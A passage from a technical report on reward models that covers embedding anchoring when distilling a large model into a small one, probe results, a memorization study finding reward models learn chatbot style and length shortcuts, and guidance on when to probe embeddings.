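SEAM is an older method in which the large model writes reasons and the small one uses them to choose the label. Its results show why the net score is useful. SEAM's student beats the teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful, more than the anchored student does, but loses 15.67 points on HelpSteer3. Its net transfer score is therefore −5.72, compared with 8.19 for anchoring.

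Results elsewhere were mixed. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the anchoring strength or the anchored layer didn't fix this. Strong anchoring also hurt, so the goal is not to stay as close as possible to the pretrained embedding. The smallest of the three values of λ that Le and colleagues tried worked best, and an even smaller one might work better.

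The teacher's mistakes also don't explain most of the loss from changing datasets. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while one trained on Anthropic Helpful got 72.6%. This gap averaged 5.22 points across all the changes of dataset. Students trailed a model trained on the target dataset by 6.37 points without anchoring and 5.45 points with it, so anchoring recovered about a seventh of that loss.

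Le and colleagues then probed the embeddings after fine-tuning. They froze the students trained on HelpSteer3, fitted a linear probe to each with HelpSteer3's original labels, and tested the probes on all three datasets. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the student with anchoring and the one without. The second column can be calculated from the accuracies above.

| Test data | Gain in reward-model accuracy | Gain in probe accuracy |
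|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.86 | 4.12 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 6.73 | 4.89 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.13 | 0.92 |

The probe correctly predicts that anchoring helps on all three datasets, but it predicts the size of the gain poorly. The gain it measures is more than twice the reward model's on HelpSteer3 and less than a third of the reward model's on UltraFeedback. This may be partly because the probe was trained on the original labels, while the student's own head was trained on the teacher's. The comparison also covers only one pair of students, so it can't show how well such probes would rank a larger set of embeddings.

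### Learning the dataset instead of the preference

Fine-tuning can raise accuracy by teaching a network the quirks of a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested for this on PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on different subsets of users. Any given pair was in the training data of 20 of these models and missing from that of the other five. This let them calculate the pair's *counterfactual memorization*:

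average probability given to the correct choice by the 20 models − average probability given to it by the other five.

If the models trained on a pair assign the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other models assign it 0.4, the score is 0.5. The models trained on that pair have memorized it, because nothing else they learned would have led them to the right answer. Verhoeven and colleagues then checked which of 84 properties of the responses, and which facts about the users and the data collection, were associated with high scores.

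In PRISM, 21 chatbots wrote the responses, and which chatbots had written a pair was among the strongest predictors. The reward models seem to have learned the style of the popular chatbots and memorized the cases in which a less popular one won. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics. In both datasets, the reward models favoured longer responses, even where a short one was better.

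The reward models also memorized pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response. Ideally they would learn a general rule for these clear cases and memorize only the difficult ones. Training on a clear pair made the models much more confident about that pair, but they did hardly better than usual on clear pairs they hadn't seen.

The models still ranked most unseen pairs correctly. Their failures were concentrated in pairs where a shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, such as those where the user chose a very short answer. The study reports associations, so it can't prove that the shortcuts caused the errors. Its estimates are also noisy because it used only five models per held-out pair.

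The chatbot styles are the most troublesome finding for anyone comparing embeddings. A reward model that recognizes them will do well on held-out users if the same 21 chatbots wrote the responses, but worse on responses from a chatbot that wasn't in its training data. Measuring before fine-tuning doesn't avoid this problem, because a probe on a frozen embedding could detect the same styles. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from some chatbots.

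### When to measure

If the network will stay frozen in use, only its frozen embedding needs testing. A developer who plans to fine-tune one of many base models can use scores from before fine-tuning to make a shortlist, then fine-tune the models on it and compare the results. The experiments of Ahrabian and colleagues took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so fine-tuning ten candidates instead of forty would save a lot of compute. A shortlist of five would save more, but the benchmarks are least reliable for a list that short. A linear probe for the features that matter might do better than general benchmarks. Mehri and Schütze's results make that worth trying, but they don't establish it for rewards.

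LoRe and similar methods build on a network already fine-tuned on general preferences, so the relevant score for them is the one taken after that fine-tuning. A test of the original language model could miss information lost during fine-tuning, such as the apparent drop in information about harmfulness in RM-Gemma-2B.

Probing the embedding both before and after fine-tuning is most useful for finding the cause of a failure. If a probe can detect a feature before fine-tuning but not after, fine-tuning has damaged it, and anchoring or training the head first may help. If the probe fails both times, the developer probably needs a different base model or different pretraining. If it succeeds both times but the reward model doesn't use the feature, the preference labels are probably the cause. The two probes need the same number of labels and must take the embedding from the same place, since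 the last token's embedding can change far more than the average over a response. The test pairs should come from a different dataset than the one used for fine-tuning.
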